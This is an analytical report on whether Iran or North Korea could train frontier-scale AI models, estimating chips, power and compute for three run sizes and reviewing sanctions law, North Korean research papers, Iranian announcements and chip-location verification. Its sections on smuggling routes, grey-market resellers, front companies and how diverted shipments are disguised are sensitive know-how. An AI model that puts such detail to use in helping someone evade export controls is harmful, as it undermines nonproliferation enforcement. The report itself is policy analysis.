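# Whether Iran or North Korea could host frontier-scale AI training

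## What frontier-scale training requires

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and some proposals for preventing dangerous AI would have governments agree on a ceiling for the size of any one training run. The ceiling would bind only the states that accept it, so a state that stayed out could become a *training haven*, where a government or company carries out training that other states ban or limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists countries outside its proposed agreement among the threats that could make it fail. Iran and North Korea are the usual candidates because both are already under heavy sanctions, so threatening them with more has less effect.

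*Frontier-scale training* means a run that uses about as much computation as the largest runs in the world at the time. That amount has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the chips, power and computation behind AI models. A run that counts as frontier-scale one year may therefore be too small to count the next.

### How training works

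A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers called *weights* or parameters, which are set during training. A computer runs trillions of tokens (short words or parts of longer ones) through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then usually do *post-training*, which trains the model further for a purpose such as following instructions or writing code and usually takes far less computation than the original run. *Inference* is running the trained model to get answers or actions from it.

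Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, wherever it was trained. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and these models are called *open-weight models*.

AI training runs on *accelerators*, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. A large training run would take one accelerator thousands of years, so developers connect many into a *cluster* that works on a single model. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count computing power in *H100-equivalents*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calculates these by dividing a chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second.

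The unit for the size of the job itself is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Two routes lead to a total. The more direct one starts from the model. Passing one token through it takes about two FLOP per weight, and working out the adjustments takes about twice as much again, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses six FLOP per weight per token as the rule of thumb for training. The other route starts from the hardware, and it's the more useful one for asking what a country would have to get hold of. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give it as a product of four things:

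FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Chips in a large cluster reach only a share of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts this share at 30–50% for large runs.

An H100's peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, half its 8-bit peak. If it achieves 40% of that 16-bit peak for 100 days, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds). Dividing a training run's total FLOP by this figure gives the number of H100s needed to complete it in 100 days.

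### Three levels

This section distinguishes three sizes of training run. Level 1 is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest published estimate for a 2025 model, which is for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI. Level 2 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, rounded from Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Level 3 is 10²⁴ FLOP, the *training cap* (a legal limit on the size of a run) that Scher and colleagues propose.

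| | Training computation | H100s needed (100 days, 40% of peak) | H100s at 50% and at 30% of peak | Peak power (at 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 116,000 to 193,000 | 200 MW |
| Level 2: GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5,800 | 4,600 to 7,700 | 8 MW |
| Level 3: proposed cap | 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 230 to 390 | 0.4 MW |

The power column follows Epoch AI's formula for a cluster. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The processors, switches and other equipment around it multiply that by 1.82, and cooling and electrical losses in an efficient modern building multiply it again by 1.08. Each chip therefore needs about 1.4 kilowatts at peak.

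The 100-day run length is a convention, and a government willing to wait could train for longer. A year-long run at the same efficiency would need about 40,000 chips for Level 1, 1,600 for Level 2 and 80 for Level 3. A developer can also spread a run over several clusters, which Epoch AI expects companies to do if they can't keep lengthening their runs. Neither approach changes the total amount of computation required. Because the field moves so fast, a model from a slower run would also have to compete with whatever others had built by the time it was finished.

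### How far to trust the inputs

The 40% figure is a little generous. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Together, these figures imply that each chip delivered about 34% of its peak. Meta is very experienced at this, and a team building its first big cluster from smuggled or mixed parts would presumably do worse.

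Grok 4 fits the formula less closely. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, while the formula gives 347 million at 40% utilization. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million hours, the chips would have had to run at about 56% of their 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range. xAI may have done part of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, or either the FLOP or the chip-hour estimate may be off. Epoch warns that both rely on public statements from xAI that are "often vague". Using Epoch's chip-hours, a 100-day run would need about 100,000 H100s instead of 145,000. Epoch also assumes more surrounding equipment and heavier cooling than the table does, which would raise peak power for 145,000 chips to nearly 250 megawatts. If the FLOP figure is right, the Level 1 hardware estimates are accurate to within a factor of about two.

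The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is even less certain. OpenAI never published the figure, and Epoch AI classes its own estimate as speculative because it rests on secondhand reports. By Epoch's definition, a speculative estimate has a 90% interval that extends a factor of 31 in each direction, which here runs from below Level 3 to above Level 1. Level 2 is therefore best treated as a fixed amount of computation, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, named after GPT-4. The chip count for that amount is sound regardless of how much compute OpenAI used.

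All three levels also exclude the compute used for experiments, because training compute by convention covers only the final run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs, and that other laboratories show the same pattern. A newcomer could skip many of those experiments by copying published methods, but not all.

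### Where the frontier stood in 2026

Level 1 describes 2025, and larger runs very probably exist. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that companies often keep the exact computation behind their frontier models secret. A search for compute estimates of the closed frontier models of 2026 found none. SpaceX, which now owns the xAI business, said in an investor filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

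If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a frontier run one year after Grok 4 would take about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 720,000 H100s running for 100 days. This extrapolation could be well off because growth is uneven from model to model. Epoch AI has argued, for example, that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Still, anyone who says in late 2026 that a country "could do frontier-scale training" based on a Level 1 cluster is probably describing last year's frontier.

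Data centers are easier to observe than training runs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in November, lists the site that Amazon operates for Anthropic at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. The true value is within a factor of 1.4 of such an estimate about 80% of the time. A Level 1 cluster of H100s would need about 185 megawatts, also excluding cooling, which is about a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity.

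The gap is wider in computing power, because Colossus 2 runs newer and more efficient chips. It has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. If the whole site worked on one job at 40% of peak, it would finish a Level 1 run in 13 days, a Level 2 run in about 12 hours and a Level 3 run in under 40 minutes, though in practice three companies share it. An independent calculation supports the order of magnitude. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the leading site of December 2025 could do more than 20 such runs a month, and the formula above gives about 19 for the site that held the record when he wrote. Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

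Training on less efficient chips takes more chips and more power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives revised figures for Huawei's data centre at Horinger of about 112,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s and drawing 170 megawatts. At that ratio, a Level 1 run would need roughly 200,000 Ascends and 300 megawatts. This matters for any state more likely to receive Chinese hardware than American.

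### DeepSeek-V3, between the cap and GPT-4

The best-documented example of a strong model from a modest cluster is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released as an open-weight model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which works out to about 57 days. The H800 is a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The training run was a sixth of Level 2 and a little over three times Level 3, and it would have been illegal under the proposed cap.

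DeepSeek reports results comparable to those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took more than ten times as much computation to train, though this estimate is imprecise because Epoch AI inferred it from test scores. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions that some observers doubt DeepSeek's numbers. But the reported chip-hours are consistent with the model's size, since they imply that the chips ran at about 34% of their peak 16-bit speed, the same as Meta achieved. DeepSeek says the chip-hours exclude earlier research and trial runs.

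Apertus-70B, a Swiss public-sector model, is in the same range as DeepSeek. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists its training at about 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 H200s, which are close relatives of the H100. By the rule of thumb, that is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A small, rich, unsanctioned country can therefore train a model at this scale with public money.

The computation needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling, by about a factor of three a year in the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If that average held from GPT-4's release to the autumn of 2026, matching GPT-4 would by now take around 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the proposed cap. The gains vary widely from year to year, and only people who know the newer methods benefit from them. Still, matching a known model takes fewer chips over time, even as keeping up with the frontier takes more.

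### Why one answer will not do

Level 1 requires 145,000 chips, 500 times the 290 required for Level 3, so the two levels pose different problems for a government trying to reach them and for anyone trying to stop it. The Level 3 hardware is 37 ordinary eight-chip servers, which fit in a large room and draw less than half a megawatt. Level 2 requires a mid-sized data centre. Level 1 requires an industrial project on the scale of those that analysts track in satellite pictures as the cooling plant is built. Epoch AI concentrates on sites that will reach about 100 megawatts and says that smaller ones are harder to find. Levels 2 and 3 are far below that size. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the AI computing power operating worldwide at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s. A Level 1 cluster would be about 1% of that total. A Level 3 cluster would be about one part in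 50,000, which is small enough that the chips could go missing from the trade unnoticed.

An agreement would also change the significance of each level. Today a Level 2 run is unremarkable for any large laboratory. If the major powers agreed to stop all new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and complied, a state's Level 2 run would use 20 times the compute allowed under their limit. The state still wouldn't catch up with models the signatories had trained before the limit, unless better methods made up the difference.

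The word "host" is also ambiguous. Here, hosting a run means having the cluster on a country's own territory, with the chips, power supply and engineers to keep it going. This gives the country control, since no foreign operator can switch the cluster off.

*Commissioning* a run means having it done abroad on someone else's cluster. Much of the industry already works this way. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the Colossus sites, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the filing that Willison quotes. A renter needs no power station or smuggled chips, but it does need an owner willing to rent to it. For Iran or North Korea, that would most likely be a *patron state*, a stronger country such as China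 or Russia that could supply chips or computing time. If the patron had signed the agreement, a banned run in its data centres would put it in breach, whoever had ordered the run.

Using a finished model requires only inference, which takes two FLOP per active weight per token, compared with six for training, and a user needs far fewer tokens. Producing a billion tokens with DeepSeek-V3, several thousand books' worth of text, takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the same rule of thumb, or 1/44,000 of the compute used to train it. Adapting the model also requires post-training, and the compute for that varies widely. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to post-train V3, less than 0.2% of the model's total. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used about 258,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement-learning stage (training by trial and reward) of its M1 model. That stage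 ran on 512 H800s for three weeks and used more than a third of the chip-hours in a whole Level 3 run.

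## Getting chips past sanctions

North Korean scientists have named in published papers the Nvidia chips they use. Iranian officials talk about their hardware far more often, but they don't publicly give model names or quantities. Neither country can legally buy an H100 from Nvidia, so frontier-scale training in either one would depend on how many chips smugglers can bring in and whether engineers can build them into a working cluster.

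### The law on each country

Nvidia designs the H100 chip in California and a Taiwanese company manufactures it, but the US Commerce Department's export rules apply to it anywhere in the world, including when a second or third owner resells it. The rules also cover many foreign chips made with American tools or designs.

The Commerce Department requires a licence to send nearly anything except food and medicine to North Korea, so an old gaming card needs one just as an H100 does. Iran is restricted mainly by a Treasury embargo, which bars US companies from almost all trade with the country and bars foreign companies from passing on controlled American goods. Both countries are also subject to special licence rules for advanced AI chips, which the Commerce Department wrote for China in 2022 and extended to more countries in 2023. These rules would still apply to Iran if a deal ended only the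 embargo.

The United Nations treats the two countries very differently. Security Council Resolution 2321 (2016) requires states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with anyone who represents North Korea or is sponsored by its government. Medical exchanges are exempt, and cooperation in other fields needs either a UN committee's approval or a formal finding that it won't help the weapons programmes. Resolution 2397 (December 2017) banned the supply of all goods in the customs chapters for machinery and electrical equipment, which include computers, their parts and integrated circuits. China and Russia voted for both resolutions. The ban covers graphics cards of any age, so a Chinese or Russian official who knowingly lets one through to North Korea is helping to break a binding resolution.

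No such ban covers Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted, and these came back into force in late September 2025. The restored resolutions date from 2006 to 2010 and cover Iran's nuclear work, missiles and arms trade. They require states to block any item they judge would help with enrichment or a nuclear delivery system, but they don't prohibit ordinary computers. Russia and China also deny that the restoration was valid. A Chinese firm could therefore ship accelerators to an Iranian university without breaking any UN rule that Beijing recognises, while the same shipment to Pyongyang would break one that Beijing voted for. This difference matters a good deal to anyone thinking of selling Chinese chips, but little to a smuggler of American ones, who breaks US law either way.

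Sanctions monitoring has weakened. A UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the North Korea sanctions until its mandate expired in April 2024, a month after Russia vetoed its renewal. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work, but the team has no UN mandate and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. Its May 2025 report dealt with arms. According to Kim's *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, the report concluded that Russia had been sending North Korea air defence and electronic warfare equipment since November 2024. For Iran, the return of sanctions formally revives a UN committee and expert panel, but both need consensus in the Security Council, where two permanent members reject their legal basis. That leaves most of the enforcement on chips to US agencies.

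North Korean researchers have worked on AI with colleagues abroad despite the ban on scientific cooperation. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) mapped this work using journal articles and conference papers. Such publications are also the best public evidence of North Korea's hardware.

### What North Korean papers reveal

Machine learning researchers usually report the hardware they used when they publish an experiment. The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a state think tank in Seoul with ties to South Korea's intelligence service, has used these details in North Korean papers to piece together what equipment the country has.

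In INSS's first study, published in November 2025, the researcher found several papers that named Nvidia chips or based their experiments on such chips' computing power. She thought the hardware probably came through a network centred on China, with shipping and finance in Southeast Asia. According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), the study traced North Korean work on lightweight algorithms, which can handle tasks such as face recognition and speech synthesis with little power and little data, back to the late 1990s. Some coverage of the study misnamed the hardware, including Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, which refers to a nonexistent "GeForce RTX 2700" instead of the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018.

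A second INSS study, of June 2026, covered papers that Kim Il Sung University, the State Academy of Sciences and the University of Sciences published in international journals between 2023 and 2026. The Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026) lists the hardware it found in *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡*: Nvidia's Tesla P100, a data-centre chip from 2016, the RTX 2070, and the Snapdragon 820, a Qualcomm processor for smartphones. INSS took the phone chip as a sign that researchers had begun to test AI on small devices as well as on servers. It concluded that North Korea has at least institute-level servers and consumer graphics cards, enough to repeat experiments in surveillance, speech and video tracking. It didn't claim to have found a large computing centre.

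The numbers of chips are tiny. A third INSS paper, *INSS "북한 AI '지혜의 샘', 해외모델 개조했을 것"* (박, November 2026), concludes that North Korea's first publicly shown chat program is probably an adapted foreign model. It bases this on the hardware used in North Korean research. A 2022 Kim Il Sung University paper used four Titan XP cards from 2017, and a 2025 State Academy of Sciences paper used a single P100. INSS estimates that training a conversational model from scratch on four Titan XPs would take decades.

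That estimate holds up. A Titan XP peaks at about 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Four of them running at 40% of peak perform about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a year, or 1.8 × 10²² in thirty years, which is enough to train a model with 7 billion weights on some 430 billion tokens of text. A Level 3 run would take the four cards 1,600 years. The P100 is somewhat faster in 16-bit arithmetic, at about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Matching one H100 takes fifty P100s, and a Level 3 run in 100 days takes 14,500.

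Published papers give a minimum estimate of North Korea's hardware, because military laboratories don't publish and a scientist writing for a foreign journal has every reason to leave out a recent chip that arrived illegally. Face recognition research also needs only one card, so a paper on it reveals little about what other hardware the laboratory has. Papers can also overstate the country's hardware, because a joint paper may report an experiment that a foreign co-author ran on a machine outside North Korea. Still, the papers show that chips get past the embargo. Nvidia released the RTX 2070 ten months after the Security Council adopted Resolution 2397, as 박 points out, so any card of that type inside the country arrived after the ban. INSS suggests second-hand markets and third countries as the likely routes, without proof of either. HRF, a human rights group, restated this as fact, saying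 that the chips were smuggled second-hand goods.

Other specialists in Seoul agree about the shortage. In a talk covered by 머니투데이's *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'* (2026), Choe Hyun-gyu of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information puts North Korea well behind on infrastructure and hardware, and short of the stage at which a country builds large models with large capital, though he rejects the common view that it can't develop AI at all. 윤 (2025), in *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, names hardware among the structural limits, along with energy and the lack of data on a closed national network. Kim writes in late 2026 that the country "lacks advanced AI chips", but his list of older server chips, consumer cards and mobile processors seems to come from INSS, so it may not be a separate finding.

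Daily NK reported in *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) that North Korean trading companies in China had been shipping computers and parts to North Korea since the start of January, including top-end graphics chips for state agencies. According to the outlet, the customers were powerful bodies in charge of hacking teams or military research. The Seoul-based outlet relies on informants, and this account rests on one unnamed source in China. It doesn't identify hardware models, give quantities or cite documents.

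The article says that cutting-edge GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that some agencies pay that price, which suggests data-centre accelerators, since gaming cards cost less. But the sentence describes the market in general, and nobody reports seeing an invoice. If the story is true, even a small purchase would provide far more computing power than the papers suggest, since one server with eight H100s has the computing power of 400 P100s. Reaching Level 3 would take 37 such servers, and nothing in the article suggests that many.

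### What Iran has announced

Hossein Afshin, Iran's vice-president for science and technology, announced plans for a first data centre built on GPUs, the type of accelerator chip that Nvidia sells, in 2025. Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that it was unclear which GPUs he could use, and that Iran has a long history of smuggling in computer equipment for the government and for Bitcoin mining.

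In March 2025 Afshin presented a prototype of a national AI platform. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) reports that Sharif University of Technology developed it with nearly 100 researchers, and that it includes language models, software agents and a "GPU-based processing infrastructure". Officials promised that it would keep working if the country's internet connection failed, and that the final version would follow in March 2026. Sharif is under EU, British and Japanese sanctions for military work. At the launch, the university's representative on the project conceded that Iran compares badly with its neighbours in AI.

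According to Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*, apparently from 2025, Afshin told reporters that the state had procured the equipment for a national "GPU farm". He said it was working to bring every GPU online by late September, with a possible slight delay "due to the country's circumstances". This is an official's account of a purchase, relayed through Iranian news outlets. Afshin did not give the number or type of chips, the supplier or the site, so his description would fit fifty gaming cards as well as a thousand H100s.

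Independent accounts support the low end of the range. *Smart drones and smuggled chips*, published by The National in December 2025, reported that Iranian buyers have searched grey markets and paid three times the world price for Nvidia chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told the newspaper that Iran can smuggle only "small batches of legacy chips", and Alireza Karami, a specialist in industrial AI, complained of projects that depend on smuggled chips and second-tier substitutes. According to a European Union report summarised by Iran International, most of Iran's AI hardware imports come through the United Arab Emirates, with China, Turkey and India also supplying some.

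Iran's AI budget gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips it could have bought. Officials once spoke of $20 billion for AI, but The National found that the state had earmarked only $115 million. An H100 has typically sold for around $30,000. At triple that price, the whole $115 million would buy about 1,300 bare chips. Servers, networking and a building easily take half the cost of a cluster, so a more realistic maximum is about 600, and salaries and software would have to come out of the same money. The Revolutionary Guards may have a separate, unpublished budget. Still, the open evidence supports a few hundred H100-equivalents at about the most, and that is an estimate of what Iran could have afforded, since no public source confirms that it has even ten.

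The war that began with US and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 has made all this harder to check. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) reports that Iran's internet blackouts left large gaps in what outsiders know about its AI. The company judges that sanctions and isolation had severely limited Tehran's plans before the fighting started.

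### If sanctions on Iran were lifted

In July 2026 Recorded Future still described a low-level conflict and a heightened risk of a return to war. Later, as Iran approached what Iran International called a "postwar winter", headlines reported that the US House of Representatives had passed new Iran sanctions and that President Trump had signalled the war might be near its end. The new sanctions would need Senate approval and the president's signature to become law, but Congress was at least not moving toward sanctions relief.

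A deal might also do less for Iran's chip supply than one would expect. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the obvious precedent, Washington stopped punishing foreign companies for much of their business with Iran but kept the embargo on its own companies, with a few exceptions such as airliners. A similar deal would still bar Nvidia from selling to Iran. Even if the United States dropped the embargo, the separate licence rules for advanced chips would remain, and so would Iran's listing as a state sponsor of terrorism unless the deal removed it. Even American partners such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have needed Washington's approval for their large orders, and Iran would presumably be among the last to get it.

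Sanctions relief would let Iranian companies pay foreign suppliers through ordinary banks and make it less risky for dealers in Dubai to serve them, so the threefold grey-market markup should shrink. Iran could also import transformers, cooling plant and older servers more easily. Selling it the newest accelerators would still be illegal, so that trade would stay on the grey market.

### The trade into China as a yardstick

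Smugglers have moved AI chips in bulk to one country, China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to base the estimate on press reports, court records and market listings.

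Court cases since then confirm that individual networks can be large. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people over shipments that included 400 Nvidia A100s, sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so 400 of them make up a little under half of a Level 3 cluster. A month later the Justice Department announced that another network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 apiece that is around 5,300 chips, close to a Level 2 cluster. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia whose orders totaled about $2.5 billion.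 Prosecutors hadn't proved these last allegations in court when they announced them.

If 140,000 chips could slip into China in a year, why not 5,800 into Iran?

The main reason to doubt that Iran or North Korea could copy the smuggling of chips to China is that shipments to China are easier to disguise. Malaysia and Singapore have data centres that legitimately order thousands of accelerators, and a diverted shipment looks like one of those orders. China has many companies with lawful businesses and commercial data centres, as well as resellers who repair and resell the hardware. A smuggling network that expects repeat orders worth hundreds of millions can afford to set up companies with a plausible history. An order for Iran needs the same kind of cover, but there is one main customer and much less repeat business to pay for it. The penalties are also worse. A trader caught supplying Tehran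 or Pyongyang faces terrorism-related sanctions and can lose access to dollar banking, which is why the price triples.

Iran's advantages include a mid-sized economy, busy ports across the Gulf from Dubai and decades of practice at evading sanctions. US sanctions notices and indictments describe many procurement networks that bought foreign electronics for Iranian drones through front companies in Hong Kong, mainland China, Turkey and the Gulf. Most of those parts are cheap and small, though, and drone production can continue despite irregular deliveries. North Korea has almost no legitimate computer trade to serve as cover, since UN Resolution 2397 forbids all of it. Customs officers at the Chinese border can therefore stop a shipment without knowing whether it contains H100s or gaming cards. But smuggled accelerators already circulate in China, so North Korean buyers only need to find a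 Chinese reseller who has already deceived Nvidia or a Malaysian distributor.

The size of the order matters more than the skill of the smugglers. A buyer who wants 290 H100s could get them from China's existing grey market without moving the price, because that is only 0.2% of CNAS's middle estimate for one year's flow into China. An order of 5,800 would be 4% of that estimate, or more than half of CNAS's low estimate. An order of 145,000 would roughly match the middle estimate, so smugglers would have to double the flow into China and then move the extra chips across another border.

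### A pile of chips is not a cluster

Iran's success with smuggled Bitcoin miners is weak evidence that it could train frontier AI on smuggled chips. Mining machines work independently, so an operator can run a thousand of different ages in a warehouse and lose fifty without stopping the rest. Chips in a training cluster have to exchange their corrections to the model's weights after each step before starting the next, so the slowest chip or connection delays all the others. If a buyer combines A100s from one dealer with H100s from another, the faster H100s will wait for the A100s unless engineers can give the H100s more of the work and keep the load balanced.

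Memory is the first difficulty with old hardware. Standard training methods keep about 16 bytes in memory for every weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.1 terabytes. Holding that would fill 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 70 P100s with 16 gigabytes each, leaving no room for the text itself.

The chips must also exchange data fast enough. In the simplest arrangement, each copy of a 70-billion-weight model must send 140 gigabytes of corrections to its weights at every training step. That takes about 3 seconds over the 400-gigabit links common in H100 clusters, and nearly 2 minutes over the 10-gigabit connections in an ordinary server room. Engineers can split the model up, compress the corrections or send them less often, and DeepSeek managed with the slower links of its H800s. But DeepSeek's chips were identical and sat in matching servers. A smuggler must also supply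 the servers, switches and cables, some of which are about as hard to get as the accelerators.

Parts also fail often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, most of them from hardware faults. That is about one interruption per 2,100 chip-days (16,384 × 54 ÷ 419). At the same rate, the three levels compare as follows.

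| | H100s needed (100 days) | P100s for the same work | Share of the CNAS middle estimate for 2024 | Interruptions in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 145,000 | 7.25 million | 104% | 6,900, one every 21 minutes |
| Level 2 | 5,800 | 290,000 | 4% | 275, nearly three a day |
| Level 3 | 290 | 14,500 | 0.2% | 14, about one a week |

Meta had trained staff on site and could call its suppliers. A team using second-hand chips with an unknown history and no warranty should expect a higher failure rate. Replacing a dead board would mean smuggling in another, so the team would want spares from the start, perhaps 5 or 10% extra. After each interruption, the run restarts from its last saved copy. A small cluster can tolerate this even if repairs are slow, but a cluster of several thousand chips needs software that finds the faulty part and restarts the run within minutes, or it will be stopped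 much of the time.

Software is a smaller obstacle, since anyone can download Nvidia's ordinary drivers. But Iran and North Korea can't get support contracts or the engineers who come with them, and new software eventually stops supporting old chips. The 2025 edition of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its chips, dropped the generation that includes the P100 and the Titan XP, so North Korean researchers who use them are stuck with older tools. Nvidia told the *Financial Times* that data centres built from smuggled products are a losing proposition, because it supports only authorised ones. The company has an interest in playing the problem down, and Chinese buyers clearly disagree, given what they pay. The argument has more force for a buyer in Tehran, who has no repair market nearby.

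### Chips that report their location

American lawmakers want to make smuggled chips easier to trace. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require that export-controlled AI chips have some way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to report any chips they learn have been diverted. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025. Nvidia, meanwhile, built optional software that lets data-centre operators check the location of their own chips.

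One way to detect smuggled chips is to time their replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the request comes from at most about 200 kilometres away. This would expose a chip that should be in Malaysia but is in Iran. The method is less precise over short distances, such as the roughly 200 kilometres between Seoul and Pyongyang.

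In practice, neither government would let its cluster respond to an American server. The seller would know that some chips had stopped responding, but not where they were. If thousands of chips had been diverted, that would be very useful, because investigators could go back to the first buyer within weeks rather than years. A few hundred unresponsive chips would be hard to distinguish from chips that had broken down or been unplugged. A mandate for new chips would also not cover the H100s and A100s already on the grey market, which are good enough for a Level 3 run.

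### How far smuggling could take them

*Level 3 (10²⁴ FLOP).* Smuggling could supply enough chips for this level. Iran may already have them if the GPU farm exists and contains real accelerators. If not, it could probably collect the 290 H100s needed within a year or two. North Korea could plausibly do the same through China, although its papers show nothing near that scale and Daily NK's report has too little detail to establish that it has that many chips. Sanctions raise the cost and slow the work, but they can't be relied on to prevent a purchase of 37 servers, or of about ten if the government accepted a year-long run.

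Iran could possibly reach Level 2 (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP), though it is unlikely to do so by smuggling alone. That would take a network about as large as the one in the $160 million case, working for a customer that most dealers avoid, and it would have to supply a matched cluster with several hundred spares. The slower route, using about 1,600 H100s for a year, is more plausible, but at grey-market prices even those chips would cost more than Iran's known AI budget. North Korea's chances look smaller because it has less cover for the trade and there is no sign that it has ever run even a hundred accelerators together.

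Neither country can reach Level 1 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) with smuggled chips. It would take as many chips as the middle estimate for all those smuggled into China in 2024, and matching a frontier run in late 2026 would take several times more if such runs have kept growing at their usual rate. Only a foreign government willing to supply tens of thousands of chips, or to give Iran or North Korea access to its data centres, could make up the difference.

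## Chips supplied or rented by other countries

A government that can't smuggle enough accelerators could try to make its own, ask a patron state for them, or rent computing time in someone else's data centre. Iran and North Korea have no realistic prospect of making their own, and what they could be given or rent depends mostly on China.

### Making chips at home

North Korea has three known semiconductor plants, according to Digital Watch's *North Korea turns to Russia for AI development help*, which summarises reporting by NK News. No public evidence suggests that any of them can make a modern processor. A search found no similar count for Iran and no sign of an Iranian plant that could make AI accelerators.

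The hardest step to copy is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a chip's pattern onto silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, has machines that US export controls keep out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC from going beyond the 5-nanometre class this decade. TSMC began mass-producing 5-nanometre chips in 2020.

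Large chips are also hard to make without defects. If defects fall evenly across the silicon, the share of working chips is e^(−defect density × chip area). At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of chips measuring 665 square millimetres would work, and 45% of chips measuring 400. Those are roughly the sizes of the arithmetic dies (pieces of silicon) in Huawei's Ascend 910C and its successor, the Ascend 950, respectively. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies for this reason. At a new plant with ten times as many defects, about one 400-square-millimetre die in 3,000 would work.

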